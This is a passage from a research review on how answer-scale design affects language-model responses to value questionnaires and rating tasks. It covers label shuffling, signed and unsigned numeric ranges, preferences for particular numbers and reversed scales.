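### When labels and order conflict

When Kandlinger and colleagues shuffled the options, tuned models became more consistent if the options had no labels. This was the most unexpected result, because labels are supposed to make an option easier to pick out.

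The proposed cause is a conflict in symbol binding, the step in which a model connects an answer with the symbol beside it. To reply "C", the model has to select an answer, find the letter attached to it and produce that letter. On an ordinary graded scale, the symbols, positions and meanings all run in the same order, so "A" is both the first option and one end of the scale. Shuffling breaks this link, so "A" might stand for mild disagreement and "B" for strong agreement. A model that selects strong agreement may then still produce the letter that usually marks it. Without labels, the model only has to repeat the answer's wording.

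Numbers could make the conflict worse than letters do, because they express an amount. If "5" stands beside "strongly disagree" and "2" beside "strongly agree", the numbers contradict the phrases. This would fit Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that Arabic numerals stood out from four other kinds of label, and Kreutner and colleagues' finding that only formats with index labels significantly affected the match with human answers. But neither experiment shuffled the options.

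Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already used shuffling in 2023 to separate a preference for an answer from a preference for a label. They kept the letters in alphabetical order, moved the answers among them, and recorded how often the model chose each letter and each answer over all the orders. A model that always replies "A" chooses only one letter, but its answers spread evenly over the options, and the reverse is true of a model that always chooses "strongly agree". Because "A" always comes first, this design can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the first position, which would require moving the letters too.

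Removing the labels also changes the reply, since the model now writes a phrase instead of a symbol. The two changes can in principle be tested separately, because Khan and colleagues asked for the text of an option while leaving the numbers in the prompt. A fixed tendency to choose one phrase, like the one *Measuring the Machine* found, would persist however the options were shuffled and would count as consistency. Greater consistency without labels is therefore good evidence that the position and symbol of an option affect the answer less, but weaker evidence that the answers follow the question more closely.

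*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) proposes interpreting such failures by type. If an answer changes when someone replaces the labels or shuffles the options, the model probably favors a particular symbol or position. A change after a paraphrase is more serious, because the measured opinion has moved even though the question was supposed to mean the same thing. The paper adds that on opinion questions a model may treat wording, labels and order as hints about how to respond, so the variation isn't pure noise.

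The benefit of removing labels may not extend to lists that run in order, as the six PVQ options ordinarily do. Even in a reversed list, the symbols and positions follow the scale from one end to the other. Labels are more likely to conflict with the scale when the numbers run against convention, with 1 for "very much like me". A PVQ prompt that uses only phrases, like Song and colleagues' main prompt, avoids this conflict.

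## Rating texts on sixteen numeric scales

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) is one of the most systematic comparisons of answer scales. It had language models score texts written by people instead of answering a questionnaire, so none of the scores describe the models. The experiment still bears on value profiles because it crosses three features of a numeric scale, changing each while holding the other two fixed. It also uses models from 2026, whereas much of the evidence on value questionnaires comes from older models.

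Five models, each at its lowest reasoning setting, rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from American news outlets, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash.

### Changing one feature at a time

The scales had four lengths, with or without negative numbers:

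| Points | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 11 | −5 to 5 | 0 to 10 |
| 21 | −10 to 10 | 0 to 20 |

Each of these eight ranges came in two formats, one with only whole numbers and one that also allowed decimals, making sixteen scales. Jo and colleagues compared only pairs of scales that differ in a single feature. For example, they compared whole numbers from −2 to 2 with whole numbers from 1 to 5 to test the effect of sign.

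They normalised all the scores and used two measures. The first is the average absolute difference between a text's two scores, like Khan and colleagues' measure A. For the second, they divided the normalised range into equal thirds (low, middle and high) and counted the texts whose two scores fell in different thirds. A move from 0.32 to 0.35 therefore counts, but one from 0.70 to 0.98 doesn't.

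| Feature changed | Pairs of scales | Average shift | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format (whole numbers or decimals) | 8 | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Length | 24 | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 8 | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A shift of 0.1 would be half a step on the PVQ, though shifts on different items could partly cancel out when a researcher averages the items into one value score.

Changing the length moved scores by 0.128 on whole-number scales and by 0.068 on scales with decimals. Rounding causes some of the shift on whole-number scales. A three-point whole-number scale has no score at 0.25, for example, so a text that belongs there has to be scored higher or lower. If scores were spread evenly over the range, rounding alone would produce an average shift of about 0.09 across the six pairs of lengths. Scales with decimals can express every position, so rounding can't explain the 0.068.

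Some of the texts that changed category in the sixteen-scale experiment would probably have done so by chance, without any change of scale. The three open models ran at a temperature of 1.0, and Jo and colleagues report no comparison of two runs on the same scale. Scores can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven models grade texts twice with identical prompts at that setting, and the two scores matched in 64% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

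The single-feature comparisons do not fully isolate each feature. Whole-number scales with five or more points had extra verbal anchors, such as "slightly toxic", and longer scales had more of them. A third of the length comparisons also changed the lowest number from 1 to 0, because the short unsigned scales start at 1 and the long ones at 0.

All sixteen scales have an exact midpoint, and on all of them a higher number means more of the quality or a position further to the right. The results therefore don't show how removing the midpoint or reversing the scale would affect the scores. None of the scales has six points, the number used in the PVQ and the MFQ-30.

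### Negative numbers and toxicity

Toxicity scores were by far the least stable. Between 29% and 40% of the comments changed category, depending on the scale feature, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 8% to 10% of the reviews. Changing the sign produced the 40% figure, and without toxicity its average effect would be about 10% instead of 20.3%.

Political leaning and sentiment run between two opposites with a neutral middle, whereas toxicity runs from absence to strong presence. The prompt told the models to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity, so a harmless comment should get −5 on the scale from −5 to 5. Yet on the signed scales with decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of the comments in the top third, compared with 12% to 22% on the unsigned ones. Jo and colleagues think the models treated 0 as "not toxic".

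The arithmetic supports them. Let t be a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. A model that starts from 0 uses only the upper half of a signed scale, so the normalised score is

z = (1 + t) / 2.

A harmless comment then scores 0.5 instead of 0. The score exceeds 2/3 when t exceeds 1/3, so a comment with a toxicity of 0.4 moves from the middle third to the top third.

People make a similar adjustment. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, even though the end labels were the same. The negative numbers led respondents to read the low end as the opposite of the quality rather than its absence.

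The MFQ-2 resembles toxicity in this respect, and so does the relevance part of the MFQ-30, which starts at "not at all relevant". The agreement part of the MFQ-30 runs between opposites, like political leaning. The PVQ is harder to place, because "not like me at all" could mean either a lack of resemblance or a contrary character. If the effect depends on the structure of the scale, negative numbers should raise relevance ratings a lot and agreement ratings very little. This is only a hypothesis, because toxicity was the only quality of its kind in the experiment and differs from the other two qualities in more than structure.

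Evidence from another task also counts against a general rule. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numeric ranges, including 0 to 10 and −5 to 5. When converted to a scale out of 100, its average grades on these two ranges differed by less than 2 points on five of the six benchmarks and by 4.3 on the other. On a set of competition maths problems, the average was 69.7 on the unsigned range and 68.9 on the signed range. The signed average would have been about 85 if the model had treated 0 as the lowest possible grade. Perhaps the model treated quality as running from bad to good, so negative numbers had a natural meaning.

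The standard forms of the PVQ and the MFQ have no negative numbers, so this effect would arise only if a researcher renumbered them.

### What the variance shares measure

Jo and colleagues combined 40 pairs of scales with three tasks, five models and two prompt styles, which gave 1,200 estimates for each measure. They then calculated how much of the variation among these estimates each factor explains.

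| Factor | Share of variation in score shifts | Share of variation in category changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scale design | 40.3% | 8.9% |
| Task | 29.7% | 58.9% |
| Scale design and task in combination | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Model | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Style of prompt | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The 40.3% means that some pairs of scales moved scores much further than others did. It is not the part of a model's score that comes from the scale. Whether a pair differed in format, length or sign accounts for only 1.2 percentage points of it, while the particular lengths account for 17.0 points and the particular formats for 13.6. The experiment therefore gives little reason to rank length above sign in general, because the effect depends more on which scales a researcher compares than on which property differs.

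How often scores change category depends mainly on the task, probably because tasks differ in how many texts lie near a category boundary. Most film reviews were clearly positive or clearly negative, so their scores could shift somewhat without crossing a boundary. Similarly, a change of scale should seldom turn a firm rejection of a PVQ portrait into an endorsement, but it could easily reverse an answer close to the border between unlike and like.

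One of the two prompt styles included a rubric that broke each quality into several dimensions, but the rubric changed the average effect of each feature by at most 0.007. When the three open models reasoned at greater length, the average shift fell by 0.006 to 0.016, but for Qwen3.8 27B, the share of texts that changed category with the length of the scale rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

### Favoured numbers

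The scores in the sixteen-scale experiment tended to cluster on whole numbers and on the midpoint. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) studied this kind of clustering in the confidence models state in their own answers. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

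Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini's most common rating was 100, which it gave for 68.4% of the questions, although only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 used 95 most often, and the two Llama 4 models used 90.

Changing the range weakened these habits but did not remove them. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the ratings were multiples of five, although only 15 of the 74 possible ratings are. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was still 58% to 68%, and 9% to 21% of the ratings fell clearly outside the range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the ratings stayed bunched near the top. The same rating of 95 gives a normalised score of 0.95 on the usual scale but 0.875 on this shorter one.

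Dai and Wang found that ratings best separated right answers from wrong ones on a scale from 0 to 20. Their measure of efficiency, which is 1 when confidence captures all the available information about correctness, averaged 0.82 on that scale, 0.76 on the scale from 0 to 100 and 0.70 on the scale from 0 to 5. Their cut-off may have contributed to this result. They counted a rating as confident if its normalised value exceeded 0.9 (they also tried 0.95). Only a 10 passes the 0.9 cut-off on a scale from 0 to 10, while 19 and 20 both pass on a scale from 0 to 20. A scale's efficiency therefore depends partly on whether the numbers a model uses most often fall above or below the cut-off. Value items have no right answers, so this result is no reason to give the PVQ 21 options.

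Ratings also cluster on scales closer in length to those of value questionnaires. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked models to rate texts from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked models for random numbers, with no content to rate. Llama tended to give the highest numbers, Gemma tended to give the lowest and the highest, and Qwen and Mistral often gave 1. Qwen's and Mistral's tendencies were different when the range was 1 to 5, and describing a task in the prompt changed the models' tendencies considerably. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's tendencies once and use the result to correct every questionnaire.

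### How a number habit could enter a value score

Suppose that cₖ is the probability a model would give option k based on the content alone, and hₖ is how attractive it finds the number k. A simple way to combine them is

pₖ = cₖhₖ / Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ.

A model might be biased towards the number 5, giving it twice the weight of any other number. If the model would otherwise split its probability evenly between 4 and 5 for a PVQ portrait, the bias raises its expected score from 4.5 to 4.67. If it would otherwise give 6 a probability of 90% and 5 a probability of 10%, the bias lowers its expected score from 5.9 to 5.82. Centring can't remove the effect, because moving both scores towards 5 raises one and lowers the other. The shift is larger when the probability is more evenly split.

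Even renumbering the same options could then change a profile. The original MFQ-30 form numbers its options from 0 to 5, and Andersen and Dichas's version numbers them from 1 to 6. A model biased toward the number 5 would tend to choose the highest option on the original, for a normalised score of 1, and the second highest on the other version, for a score of 0.8. Normalising corrects for the different numbers only if the model chooses the same option on both forms.

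Licht and colleagues obtained better ratings by averaging all the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of taking the number the model produced. This smooths the clusters, but the probabilities already include the model's bias toward certain numbers. The larger Llama model put so much probability on one number that averaging changed its ratings less.

### Reversing the numbers

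Reversing a scale's numbering gives a favoured number a different meaning, and *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tests this on graded texts. The researchers changed "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent", recoded the scores and counted how often they matched the originals. They then subtracted this match rate from the rate at which each model repeated its own scores on the unchanged scale. Rupprecht and colleagues had no such baseline for the World Values Survey.

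The effect of the reversal is measured against how often each model repeats its scores when nothing changes. When grading summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its scores when nothing changed and 80.8% after the reversal, a drop of about 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 went from 86.2% to 81.9%, a drop of only about 4 points. The drop exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. These figures count changed scores and don't measure how far the scores moved. The best description probably also changed its place in the list, so position may have contributed.

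Dai and Wang also tried reversing the scale, with GPT-5.2 only. When the low end meant certainty, the model's efficiency fell by 0.03 on both the 0–100 and 0–20 scales.

Value items may be more exposed to these effects than many grading tasks, because a model that rates its likeness to a portrait has nothing to check the rating against. For six of the seven models, the loss was smallest when they judged whether a summary agreed with its source, which they could check, and largest when they judged its coherence or relevance. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* found a similar pattern with GPT-5-mini. Changing the numeric range moved the model's grades by more than 10 points out of 100 in 19.9% of cases on tasks that call for judgement, and in 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

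Describing every number in words, as the original PVQ form does, may only partly protect scores from changes to the scale. On a benchmark that describes each of its five scores in words, GPT-4o-mini repeated 94% of its scores when the scale was unchanged but kept only 70% when the numbers were reversed.
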